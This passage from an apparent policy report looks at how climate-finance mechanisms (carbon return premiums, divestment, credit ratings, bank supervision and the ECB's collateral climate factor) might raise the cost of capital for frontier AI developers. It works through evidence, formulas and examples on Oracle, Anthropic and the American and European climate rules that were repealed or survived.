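where e₀ and e₁ are last year's and this year's intensity, γ is the extra return investors want for each unit of intensity, and D is the ratio of the share price to the dividend. The first term is the premium. The second is the fall in price when a company turns out dirtier than expected. If D is 25, a permanent rise of 0.1 percentage points in the return investors want lowers the price by about 2.5%. A study that uses this year's intensity mixes the two effects and may find nothing.

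Using the previous year's emissions intensity, Crosignani and colleagues did find a premium. It was stronger after the Paris agreement and weaker among large companies, which helps explain why Zhang, who gave large companies more weight, did not find it. But they had to leave out a few "super emitters", mostly electricity producers, for which the relationship was negative. They suspect that intensity is a poor measure of how green those companies are. This exception is a bad sign for AI, because frontier developers are also a small group of unusual companies that account for most of the danger.

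A review cited in *The Carbon Premium* (2024) found a positive link between emissions and returns in only 9 of 26 studies. According to *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* (Powell, 2026), researchers still disagree about whether selling polluters' shares affects the companies' cost of capital at all. The evidence fits a modest premium that emerged after 2015 in some markets. It does not establish that the usual premium for direct emissions is 1.8%, and the true figure is probably lower.

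### How little divestment moves the price

Investors can also try to raise a polluter's cost of capital by refusing to own its shares, whatever they think of the financial risk. Someone else must then buy the shares they sell, and *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) calculates how far the price must fall to attract a buyer. The size of the fall depends on how much money the divesting investors control, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest.

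According to Powell, the version published in 2025 puts the objectors' share of wealth at about 2% and the correlation between clean and dirty shares at 0.93. Clean shares therefore account for about 86% of the variation in dirty ones (0.93 squared), so an investor who swaps clean shares for dirty ones takes on little new risk and needs little discount. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points. 84% of investors would have to refuse to hold dirty shares to raise it by one percentage point. Berk reports in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* that even a trade group's generous count of ethical money implies an increase of only 8 basis points.

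The estimate comes mainly from a model. When Berk and van Binsbergen studied shares that entered or left an ethical index, they could not distinguish the effect from zero, and the test was too weak to rule much out. The model also describes a boycott by a minority of investors. If every investor expects a carbon tax, there are no unworried buyers to keep the price up, so the result is a much better argument against ethical boycotts than against the idea that investors price in expected laws.

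A boycott of AI developers might have more effect than a boycott of polluters. If developers made up a larger part of the market, or their stock prices moved less closely with it, the remaining investors would need a bigger discount to hold their stock. Developers also need a great deal of new money, and Crosignani and colleagues report that Berk and van Binsbergen think investors can apply pressure better when firms sell new securities than when existing ones are traded.

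### What polluters do when capital gets dearer

Suppose investors do manage to make a polluter's capital more expensive. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that the polluter may become dirtier. Their model values a project as

value = C ÷ (r − g),

where C is next year's cash, g is its yearly growth and r is the cost of capital. Take a dirty project that pays $8 million a year without growing, and a clean one that pays $5 million next year and 3% more each year after that. At a cost of capital of 8%, both are worth $100 million. At 9%, the dirty project is worth about $89 million and the clean one about $83 million. Dearer capital has tipped the choice towards the project that pays sooner.

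A developer short of money could likewise release a model early and postpone safety research whose benefits would come later. But new data centres and longer training runs also cost money now and pay off later, so more expensive capital might also slow the work that creates the danger. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Hartzmark and Shue studied carbon emissions at American listed companies from 2002 to 2020, comparing the fifth with the highest emissions per dollar of sales to the fifth with the lowest. When a high-emission company's estimated cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tons per million dollars of sales, and when it fell into financial distress, they rose by roughly 40 to 75 tons. Emissions at the low-emission companies hardly changed, since businesses such as insurers have little pollution to add or remove.

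A failing company might pollute more for reasons unrelated to its cost of capital, so Hartzmark and Shue looked for changes in funding costs that were unrelated to how well a company was run. In years when dividends are popular with investors, for example, companies that pay high ones can raise money more cheaply. In those years, polluters that paid high dividends cut their emissions by 43 tons more per million dollars of sales than other polluters did, or about 2.6% of their usual level. This is good evidence that the cost of capital affects how much companies pollute, and that raising it for polluters can increase their emissions.

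The effect is small. The typical polluter in the paper's later calculations emits 1,309 tons per million dollars of sales, and raising its cost of capital by a full percentage point adds 6.2 tons, or about 0.5%. A higher cost of capital also makes the polluter produce less. According to Powell, the July 2026 revision of the paper weighs the two effects using a clean and a dirty company, each with sales of $35 billion. If investors favour clean industries over dirty ones and open a gap of one percentage point in the cost of capital, total emissions rise by 83,720 tons (about 0.2%). If they favour cleaner companies within the dirty industry, total emissions fall by 18,326 tons (about 0.04%), because customers can easily switch from one cement maker to another.

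Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that a company might clean up if it expected cheaper capital, but they found that sustainable funds mostly rewarded large percentage cuts in emissions by companies that were already clean. The result also depends on the surcharge applying to everything the company does. If only the dirty project in the example faced the 9% rate, the clean one would still be worth $100 million and would clearly be the better choice. Crosignani and colleagues describe research on companies' calls with investors, which suggests that green companies have perceived their own capital as cheaper since 2016. In that research's model, companies shift investment internally towards green projects. A lender to an AI developer could similarly charge less for money tied to a specific safety measure, if it could check how the developer spent it.

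Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors keep their shares and use their votes. Powell describes a study of American funds between 2013 and 2020 that gives this some support. Funds whose managers had more to gain from improving the companies they owned asked more environmental and social questions, and pollution fell at companies in which they held unusually large stakes. Powell also reports a study of 1,105 polluting American plants that were sold, which found no detectable fall in toxic pollution under the new owners, although the sellers' environmental ratings improved sharply.

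### A carbon-sized premium for an AI developer

Suppose a frontier developer raises $50 billion, and investors require an annual return 1.8 percentage points higher than they would from a safer rival. This would add $900 million a year to the developer's financing costs. The 1.8-point difference is close to the 2 points that fear of a new law added in the earlier theoretical example.

If the leading developer earned $20 billion a year more than it would in second place, and pausing for safety work lowered its chance of leading by 10 percentage points, the pause would cost it $2 billion a year in expected profit. That is more than twice what it would save by escaping the premium. Both assumptions are invented, so the last column of the table shows how far the developer's chance of leading could fall before the pause stopped paying for itself.

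| Premium applied to the developer | Rate in basis points | Yearly cost on $50 billion | Break-even fall in chance of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate for divestment | 0.44 | $2.2 million | 0.01 points |
| Divestment, with the generous count of ethical money | 8 | $40 million | 0.2 points |
| Bolton and Kacperczyk's premium for direct emissions, less half for profit surprises | 90 | $450 million | 2.25 points |
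| The same premium in full | 180 | $900 million | 4.5 points |
| Bolton and Kacperczyk's premium for suppliers' emissions | 400 | $2 billion | 10 points |

Even the larger figures overstate the mechanism's effect, because the carbon premiums in the last three rows correspond to very large differences in emissions. If the 1.8% premium shrank in proportion to the logarithm of the danger, a developer that halved its danger would save only about 41 basis points, or $200 million a year. It would pause only if pausing lowered its chance of leading by less than about one percentage point.

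The table counts only the cost of new money, but a lasting premium would also reduce the value of shares that founders, staff and early investors already own. If investors who had wanted 8% from the $1 trillion developer in the earlier example now want 9.8%, and its payouts do not grow, its value falls by 18%, or about $184 billion. Owners who hoped to sell soon would accept a long pause to avoid that loss, while owners who meant to keep their shares would lose much less. But the threat works only if owners expect the premium to last until the company becomes safer, and then to shrink. Economists disagree about whether polluters face a lasting premium, and Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds gave even the cleanest companies in dirty industries less than their market weight.

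## Credit ratings: climate risk and AI companies

A cut in a company's credit rating can raise its borrowing costs abruptly, because many lenders follow the same rating. An agency that downgraded a reckless AI developer would influence even lenders who had never studied AI. But agencies judge only whether a borrower will repay its debts, so they would have to conclude that the recklessness made the developer less likely to repay.

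### What a rating measures

S&P and Fitch grade borrowers from AAA, the safest, down to D, which means default. Moody's uses a similar scale. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into three notches. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, and BB+, one notch below it, is the highest speculative or "junk" rating. The borrower usually pays for the rating.

Rating agencies rank borrowers by credit risk but do not promise a particular default rate for each rating. S&P's long-run records suggest that roughly 0.02% of AA companies default in an average year, compared with 0.15% of BBB, 0.6% of BB and 3% of B companies.

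Default risk rises much more from one notch to the next near the bottom of the scale, so an agency that accepted the estimate of catastrophic risk in the starting example would downgrade a financially strong developer heavily and a weak one hardly at all, even if their models were equally dangerous. The developer in that example has a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that ruins it. That would raise an AA company's yearly default risk from 0.02% to 0.12%, close to the usual figure for BBB, six notches down. A BB company's risk would rise from 0.6% to 0.7%, which would probably not lower its rating by even one notch.

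Unlike a credit rating, an ESG score often measures how well a company handles ESG matters compared with others in its industry. A coal company with little debt could have a poor ESG score and a good credit rating. Breitenstein, Ciummo and Walch (2022), in *Disclosure of climate change risk in credit ratings*, found that credit rating agencies consider only the ESG matters that might affect repayment. The agencies don't consider whether the borrower's business is environmentally sustainable.

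### Where rules use ratings

Under the standard method in the Basel bank rules, a loan to a BBB- company has a risk weight of 75% and a loan to a BB+ company has one of 100%. With the 10% capital requirement used earlier, the bank's owners must fund $7.5 million of a $100 million loan to the BBB- company, or $10 million if the company is rated BB+. If their money costs 8 percentage points more than deposits, this one-notch downgrade adds about 20 basis points to the cost of the loan. The effect is not universal, because many large banks use their own models and in 2010 the United States Congress told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules.

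Investment mandates can matter more, because the insurers and pension funds that limit their holdings of junk debt are among the largest buyers of bonds.

Central banks use ratings too. When a commercial bank borrows from the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks), it must pledge assets as security. According to *Credit Ratings* (Piloiu, Reichmann and Resch, 2025), the Eurosystem deducts a smaller "haircut" from the market value of an AAA asset than from that of a BBB one, so the bank can borrow more against the AAA asset. Banks therefore have a reason to prefer highly rated bonds even if they disagree with the rating.

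Breitenstein and colleagues point to a European Union regulation that calls for the gradual removal of these automatic effects and directs financial institutions not to rely mechanically on ratings. A plan to restrain AI developers through ratings would depend on the reliance that this regulation discourages.

### How much climate risk has changed ratings

Rating agencies have spent years adding climate risk to their methods, with little effect on the ratings. Piloiu and colleagues report that ESG factors influenced about 13% to 19% of rating actions at the major agencies, but that downgrades specifically due to climate accounted for only 2% to 7%. Seven euro-area central banks also rate companies. On average, 69% of their ratings include a climate assessment, but climate risk has changed fewer than 4% of them, usually by one grade.

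Piloiu and colleagues give several reasons. A borrower's strong finances can hide its exposure, insurance can reduce it, and ratings cover only the next few years. The first applies especially well to Google and Meta, whose other businesses could cover the losses from a large AI accident.

Outsiders also find it hard to see how agencies have accounted for climate risk. Breitenstein and colleagues assessed four agencies against 11 criteria in spring 2022. They found that agencies rarely disclosed how much climate risk had changed a rating, so an investor could not work out what the rating would have been without it. In some methods, a strong governance score could cancel out a weak environmental one.

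Expected regulation has had a clearer effect. *Climate Regulatory Risks and Corporate Bonds* (Seltzer, Starks and Zhu, 2022) studies American companies' bonds around the Paris climate agreement of December 2015, which made tighter rules look more likely. Ratings of companies with high emissions or poor environmental scores fell by an average of 0.48 to 0.63 of a notch relative to other companies, which could mean that about half of them fell by a full notch. Bond spreads in the 15 highest-emitting industries rose by about 38 basis points.

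Oil prices also fell sharply that winter, which would have hurt some of the same companies whatever governments decided in Paris. But companies in the 15 industries lost a further 1.09 notches if their sites were in states that enforced environmental law more strictly, which the fall in oil prices does not obviously explain. Spreads partly recovered after the 2016 presidential election, when looser regulation became more likely. Starks reports in a blog post about the study that ratings recovered somewhat after the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the agreement.

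These effects look much larger than the 2% to 7% that Piloiu and colleagues report, but the two studies measure different things. Seltzer and colleagues studied the most exposed companies around a single political event. An agency might also attribute a downgrade to weaker expected cash flow without mentioning the climate policy that weakened it.

A later version of the paper by Seltzer and colleagues puts the rise in spreads at about 35 basis points and examines why bonds reacted more than shares. It uses a model based on the work of the economist Robert Merton, in which a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debt when the debt falls due. If the assets have no expected growth,

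chance of default = N(−d), where d = [ln(A ÷ D) − σ²T ÷ 2] ÷ (σ√T).

A is the value of the assets, D is the debt, T is the number of years until repayment and σ is how much the value of the assets varies each year. N is the normal distribution, which turns d into a probability. A company with $200 million of assets and $100 million of debt due in five years has a 9% chance of default if σ is 20%. That chance rises to 11% if the assets lose 5% of their value, or to 17% if σ rises to 25% instead.

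In the study, high-carbon companies' assets lost a little value after the Paris Agreement and recovered within months, but their value remained more uncertain. Shareholders can gain or lose from uncertainty, but lenders never receive more than the agreed repayment. Uncertainty about future AI laws could therefore raise a developer's borrowing costs even if its share price held up.

Governments' credit ratings show a similar pattern. In *From words to deeds* (2025), Cappiello, Ferrucci and colleagues studied 124 countries from 1999 to 2021. They found that unusual temperatures and natural disasters lowered ratings, but only marginally compared with ordinary economic factors. After 2015, agencies gave higher ratings to countries with lower emissions relative to the size of their economies, and to those with more ambitious emissions targets. Banks likewise received higher ESG ratings after making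 climate pledges.

The effects could become much larger. *Rising temperatures, falling ratings* (Klusak, Agarwala and colleagues, 2023) used a statistical model trained to reproduce existing government ratings from economic data, then replaced that data with projections for a warmer world. Under high emissions, 59 countries would lose an average of 0.68 notches by 2030, and 81 would lose an average of 2.18 notches by 2100. The paper estimates that the lower ratings would add $135 billion to $203 billion a year to governments' interest payments.

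These ratings are simulated and depend on estimates of how temperature affects national income. An equivalent exercise for AI would require estimating how a developer's safety practices affect its future finances, and nobody has decades of data for that.

The ECB has begun to bypass the rating agencies by applying a "climate factor", separate from the credit rating, that adjusts the value of corporate bonds pledged as security according to their exposure to transition risk. ESG Today's *ECB Expands Application of Climate Risk Factors in Collateral Framework* reports that the ECB plans to extend this to corporate loans, and that it expected the bond measure to have a limited immediate effect on banks because they pledge few corporate bonds.

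### Ratings of AI borrowers

Rating agencies have paid close attention to AI since 2025, mostly because of the borrowing that funds it. Much of their concern is about Oracle, a software company that is borrowing heavily to build data centres for AI developers. In September 2025, Moody's warned about Oracle's new AI contracts but left its rating unchanged, according to Reuters' *Moody's flags risk in Oracle's $300 billion of recently signed AI contracts* (2025). Fitch also kept its rating unchanged a month later, according to *Fitch affirms Oracle’s BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025).

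PPC Land reports that in July 2026 S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one notch above junk, citing spending on AI infrastructure. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* adds that OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion that customers have contracted to spend with Oracle. If OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would have data centres it could not fill. S&P considered Amazon, Google and Microsoft better protected because they could use spare capacity themselves.

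Frontier developers are now borrowing on their own credit. In June 2026 KBRA, a smaller American agency, rated Anthropic BB+. 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the rating using documents obtained by the Financial Times. The rating applied to about $4.4 billion of junior debt within a $35 billion deal to finance AI chips. KBRA had a company forecast and figures for revenue and adjusted operating income, but not for free cash flow. Its analysts had to make their own assumptions and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. The score measured credit risk, not safety.

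| Date | Agency and borrower | Decision | Reported basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Moody's on Oracle | No change | Risks in $300 billion of AI contracts |
| October 2025 | Fitch on Oracle | BBB kept | Investment above free cash flow, debt near 3.5 times yearly earnings |
| June 2026 | KBRA on Anthropic | BB+ | Revenue, operating income and forecasts, combined in a credit score |
| July 2026 | S&P on Oracle | Cut from BBB to BBB- | Cash shortfall, capital spending and dependence on OpenAI |

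None of the reported reasons concerns the safety of a model or liability for the harm it might cause. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) does not list either among its concerns. S&P is watching whether companies earn enough from AI, whether demand lasts, whether the industry builds too many data centres, and how to treat long contracts that resemble debt. It expects all six of the largest cloud companies to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027.

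These criteria could even penalise caution. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) reports that bond investors expect a junk rating because Anthropic has promised to spend about $901 billion on computing by 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the coming year. If a developer with such commitments delayed a profitable model to make it safer, its income would fall while its bills stayed the same. An agency might reasonably regard the delay as bad for creditors.

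AI developers care about their credit ratings. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) describes bankers pressing for investment-grade ratings soon after the companies list their shares. A better rating could save a developer a lot of money. Anthropic's junior debt in the chip deal paid about 8.5%, while the senior debt, which the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed, paid 5.75%. On $4.4 billion, that gap of 2.75 percentage points costs about $121 million a year. A better rating for Anthropic would not remove the whole gap, because junior lenders also charge more for being repaid after senior lenders.

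The climate evidence suggests a smaller figure for a change in expected regulation. Applying Seltzer and colleagues' estimate of 38 basis points to the $18 billion of junior debt in Anthropic's next planned chip deal would give a cost of about $68 million a year. That might pay for a substantial testing programme, but it is far less than the $2 billion that a pause cost the leading developer in the earlier example.

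### When a safety failure would lower a rating

Rating agencies would have to consider safety once a safety failure threatened a company's ability to repay lenders. A large uninsured claim could do this, and gaps in coverage may widen as some insurers exclude AI losses from their policies. In June 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon spill, Fitch cut BP's rating by six notches in one day, from AA to BBB.

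A richer company can absorb a larger claim. EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $112.4 billion at the end of June. The company's $81.3 billion share offering in November could have raised the total to more than $190 billion, before any new spending. A $20 billion claim would use up about a tenth of that and might not change the rating, but a $200 billion claim almost certainly would.

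A forced shutdown could do as much damage as a successful lawsuit. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 许, and its infrastructure commitments for the coming year average almost $18 billion a quarter. If a government stopped Anthropic from selling its models for three months, the company could lose most of a quarter's revenue while still owing those payments. A shutdown at OpenAI could also weaken Oracle, so Oracle's lenders have an indirect interest in OpenAI's safety.

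Even so, rating agencies may respond slowly. Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Moody's lowered Boeing's rating by one notch that December, when the company was about to suspend production of the plane. Boeing also had other aircraft to sell and a large defence business, while a developer that depends on a few models has no comparable range of products.

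Where the law requires a licence, losing it would have a similar effect to a shutdown and might last longer. The United States has no federal licence for frontier models. If it introduced one that depended on regular inspections, rating agencies could downgrade a company when it failed an inspection, before anybody was hurt. The fall in ratings after the Paris agreement suggests that they might downgrade companies even earlier, when such a law became likely.

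Liability law can have the same effect, as it did for the Californian electricity company PG&E. Its equipment had started wildfires, and state law could make it pay for the damage even if it had not been negligent. S&P lowered PG&E's rating repeatedly as the expected claims grew. But an agency can recognise a liability risk and still badly underestimate how soon it will matter. PG&E had an investment-grade rating from S&P until about three weeks before it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

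### The issuer-pays conflict and 2008

An agency that gives harsh ratings may lose customers to a more lenient one. Before the 2008 crisis, agencies competed to rate securities built from American mortgages. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. S&P later paid $1.375 billion and Moody's paid $864 million to settle American government claims over their ratings.

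The agencies' record was much better on ordinary company bonds than on mortgage securities. Mortgage securities were unusual because a few banks brought the agencies a great deal of repeat business and could adjust each security until it earned the desired grade. Frontier AI shares some of these features. A few companies are raising very large sums, and S&P Global Ratings notes that they increasingly use special-purpose companies and guarantees that make credit harder to analyse. The mortgage models also relied on data from a period without a severe national fall in house prices, and agencies would have no relevant history for AI catastrophes.

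Some critics think rating agencies are already too generous. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, objects to Oracle keeping an investment-grade rating after its downgrade. Euronext reports that Oracle's debt was about 4.3 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and similar items, while the ratio was below one for each of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

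The main reason to doubt that ratings could govern catastrophic risk is that even a completely independent agency would ignore harm that did not affect repayment. The conflict of interest matters less. KBRA gave Anthropic a junk rating, and S&P downgraded Oracle despite its importance as a customer. The central banks that rate companies themselves do not compete for borrowers' fees, yet climate risk changed fewer than 4% of their ratings.

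Investors can also disagree with a rating. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* that bonds issued by SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI, soon traded at wider spreads than their rating implied. Lenders who suspect a rating is too lenient can charge more interest, although they too care about repayment.

### Safety grades of AI companies

The AI Safety Index comes much closer to measuring danger to the public. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. For the July 2025 edition, independent experts graded seven companies from A to F, using 33 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and plans for controlling very capable systems. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent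 existential catastrophe.

Credit ratings rank some of these companies in the opposite order from their safety grades. In 2025 S&P rated Meta AA-, while KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, seven notches lower. The two kinds of grade are compatible, because Meta could be far more likely to repay a loan and still take less care with its models. A lender who used these credit ratings to judge safety would choose the company with the lower safety grade.

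The companies do not pay for their safety grades, which removes one conflict of interest. But the experts rely on public documents and on answers the companies volunteer, and they mostly judge policies and practices. Nobody can yet check whether a company graded C causes fewer disasters than one graded D, whereas S&P can compare its ratings with decades of defaults. Some developers may distrust a grader that has campaigned for a pause in AI development.

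No bank capital rule or central bank collateral rule relies on the index, so a D grade has no automatic financial consequence for a developer. A legislature could change that by letting supervisors set a higher risk weight for loans to developers with poor safety grades. The ECB's climate factor shows that an authority can add a separate adjustment without waiting for credit agencies to change their methods, though the ECB uses it to protect itself from financial loss. If safety grades affected risk weights, whoever awarded them would face the same pressure from developers' bankers that S&P and Moody's face now.

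## Policy history: which climate rules lasted

An AI developer has little reason to pay for lasting safety measures if it expects the next government to drop the rule that rewards them. Climate rules for finance have existed long enough to show which kinds survive a change of government. Since January 2025, US federal authorities have abandoned or begun to repeal their main ones, and the European Union has narrowed its reporting law. Meanwhile, the ECB has fined banks for neglecting climate risk and reduced how much they can borrow against assets exposed to it.

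### The American withdrawals

The Federal Reserve joined the NGFS in December 2020, shortly after Joe Biden won the presidency. It announced its departure on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration, saying that the network had moved into matters outside the Fed's statutory mandate. Yung's *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium* reports that the governors voted 5–0 to leave, with two abstentions. Banking Dive reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, left the following Tuesday. Membership had placed no duties on American banks, so these exits mattered mainly as a signal. The network kept growing, from 144 members in December 2024 to 147 a year later.

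The next withdrawal did concern banks directly. In October 2023 the Fed, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued principles on managing climate risk for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The OCC pulled out in March 2025, and all three agencies dropped the principles that October. In *Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions*, the agencies argued that existing standards already require banks to manage every material risk, including emerging ones, and worried that separate climate principles could distract banks from other dangers. Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025) reports that Trump and Republican lawmakers had pressed for the change.

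An American bank may still charge a coal company more because a carbon tax could ruin the company. But an examiner who thinks the bank has ignored this risk can no longer cite a text describing what the bank should have done.

The SEC's climate rule had a stronger legal form but never took effect. The commissioners adopted it three to two in March 2024. It would have required listed companies to report material information about how climate risks affected their strategy and outlook, and what they had done about those risks (Harvard EELP, *SEC Climate Rescission*, 2026). Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month while the courts considered it. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule. The appeals court then put the case on hold until the SEC either resumed its defence or changed the rule through the formal procedure.

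On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the whole rule. In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC argues that it lacked the legal authority to adopt the rule, and that the rule would be bad policy anyway because its costs outweigh the value of the information to some investors. Public comments closed on 3 August. Managers of public pension funds asked the SEC to keep the rule because they cannot always get the information elsewhere, according to *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026). If the SEC finalizes the repeal, opponents could challenge it in court.

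Formal procedure therefore slows a rule's repeal but does not keep the rule working in the meantime. The ordinary duty to disclose material risks remains, and Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that SEC guidance from 2010 still applies it to climate change. A similar duty already covers AI risks that are material to a company's investors, and it would probably outlast any AI-specific rule that a later commission disliked.

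### Retreats outside the United States

In 2023 the Basel Committee, which writes the international bank rules, proposed adding climate disclosures to Pillar 3. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information so that investors can discipline them. In June 2025 the Committee instead published a voluntary framework and left each country to decide whether to use it. ESG Today's *Basel Committee Releases Voluntary Framework for Banks' Disclosure of Climate Risks* attributes the change to American pressure. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, and although its members promise to put its standards into national law, that promise doesn't cover a voluntary framework. Mayer Brown's *Out With a Whimper* (2025) predicted that the framework would have at best a minor effect in the United States and Europe.

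The European Union weakened its rules less for the largest companies than for the rest. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 would eventually have applied to about 50,000 companies. In December 2025 the European Parliament and member governments agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual turnover. The European Commission had estimated that its own, slightly milder proposal would exempt about 80% of the companies. The negotiators kept double materiality but dropped a separate law's requirement that large companies adopt climate transition plans. A reporting law for AI could survive similar cuts mostly intact, since the companies that matter most are very large.

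Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance voted to close it in October 2025. The six largest American banks had left between December 2024 and January 2025, after Republican officials accused climate alliances of breaking competition law by organising a boycott of fossil fuels. The remaining members loosened their commitments in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance's pledges had produced no detectable cut in lending to polluters, so closing it probably did little harm to the climate. Lenders who jointly agreed to avoid reckless AI developers could also be accused of breaking competition law.

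### What the ECB kept

The ECB has fined two banks for failing to assess their climate risks on time. In November 2025 it imposed penalties of €187,650 on Abanca, a Spanish lender. These were the first of their kind, according to Central Banking's *ECB fines Spanish bank for not complying with climate rules*. In February 2026 the ECB fined Crédit Agricole €7,551,050 for missing its deadline by 75 days, or about €100,700 a day. The fine was roughly 0.1% of the bank's 2024 profit.

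Crédit Agricole replied that climate risk was "immaterial" for the group as a whole and that the detail the ECB wanted had required extensive work, according to *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures*. The ECB penalised the bank for failing to find out in time whether the risk was large, without ruling that it was. Neither bank had to reduce any loan or charge polluters more.

Enforcement was also slow. The ECB published its expectations in 2020, ran a stress test and a review in 2022, and then sent every large bank a letter with deadlines. When Crédit Agricole fell short, the ECB issued a binding decision in February 2024 and fined the bank two years later. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in the five years between the published expectations and the fine.

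The climate factor has a more direct financial effect. It comes on top of the usual haircut on the assets that banks pledge. Broeders and Gybas, two ECB staff members, explain the calculation in *Climate factors* (2026):

amount the bank can borrow = market value × (1 − haircut) × climate factor.

A bond worth €100 with a haircut of 10% used to support €90 of borrowing. With a climate factor of 0.978, it supports €88. To set the factor, the ECB first gives each bond a score:

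score = stressor × exposure × √(years to repayment).

The stressor is the fall in asset values that the ECB's stress test projects for the company's industry. Exposure depends on the company's own emissions, its targets and the quality of its disclosures. The score rises with the square root of the bond's maturity, so a nine-year bond gets three times the score of a one-year bond from the same company. The ECB then converts the scores into factors within a narrow range.

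This design can distinguish a cleaner steelmaker from a dirtier one, which some of the bank-loan studies could not. An authority could build an AI version, with a stressor for a sudden licensing law and an exposure score based on each developer's safety record. The exposure score would be the hard part, because much of the firm-level information for climate comes from emissions, which have no direct equivalent in AI.

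The factor took effect for corporate bonds on 15 June 2026. On 24 July the ECB decided to extend it to corporate loans, no earlier than the end of 2027, and capped the reduction at 5%. The extension is considerable, since corporate loans make up 29% of the assets that banks pledge and corporate bonds less than 2%, according to Green Central Banking's *ECB expands its climate factor to shield the EU from climate-related shocks* (2026). The Bank of England introduced its own version in June 2026 and will not accept bonds from companies that mine coal.

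The effect on any one borrower should still be tiny. At the 5% cap, the €100 bond would support €85.50 of borrowing, so the bank would have to find €4.50 elsewhere. If other funding cost half a percentage point more, the bank would pay about 2 cents more a year, or 2 basis points on the bond. It would bear even that cost only if it wanted to borrow as much as its collateral allows, which few banks currently do.

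### Why some rules survived

The rules that survived were harder for politicians to reach.

| Measure | Who could end or weaken it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC climate rule | A majority of the commissioners, after public consultation | Suspended since April 2024, repeal proposed |
| American bank principles | The three agencies, by publishing a notice | Rescinded |
| Basel disclosure framework | The Committee's members | Voluntary |
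| EU reporting law | The European Parliament and member governments | Much narrower |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Its member banks | Closed |
| ECB penalties and climate factor | The ECB itself, or the EU's Court of Justice | In force, climate factor due to expand |

The American president appoints the leaders of the SEC, the FDIC and the OCC, while the ECB's independence comes from a treaty that every member state would have to agree to change. The ECB kept its climate rules while European legislators in the same political environment were cutting theirs, which suggests that legal independence helped. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Fed left the NGFS before the new president had taken office, even though Fed governors serve terms of up to 14 years.

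The ECB's rules may also have lasted because they affect banks so little. No bank would spend heavily on lobbying against 2 basis points. A charge large enough to make a frontier developer delay a profitable model would cost it billions of dollars, giving it a strong reason to fight the charge in the legislature and the courts. Six measures are too few to tell these explanations apart, but anyone proposing rules for AI should not assume that rules with a much stronger effect would last as well as the ECB's.

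### What supervisors are allowed to care about

The Fed's statement about its mandate belongs to an older dispute. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said in January 2023 that it would not become a climate policymaker. He argued that elected representatives should decide how to address climate change, and that the Fed would endanger its independence by pursuing social goals that Congress had not given it. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, said a few months later that climate change was real but did not seriously threaten large American banks. On this view, a supervisor may consider whether an oil company will repay a loan, but not whether the world would be better if the company could not borrow. State financial officers who supported the SEC's repeal argued similarly that the SEC "is not a climate regulator", according to West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule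 rescission*.

Those who disagree point out that banks help finance the emissions that may later damage them. Each bank's loans add very little to the danger, so no bank has a reason to hold back, but all the loans together may weaken the whole financial system. Only a supervisor can take account of this combined effect, and its duty to protect the system arguably includes reducing the cause. The ECB can add a legal argument that the Fed cannot. According to The GRC Report's *ECB Weaves Climate & Nature Risks Deeper Into Monetary Policy & Supervision*, the ECB cites the effects of climate change on prices and financial stability, as well as EU treaties that require policymakers to take environmental protection into account.

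In practice the ECB has mostly stayed within the narrower view. It presents the climate factor as protection for its own balance sheet, and it penalised Abanca and Crédit Agricole for not assessing the climate risks they faced. A narrow justification probably makes a rule easier to defend in court, but it does not guarantee that the rule will last. The American principles were withdrawn even though they also concerned only banks' own risks.

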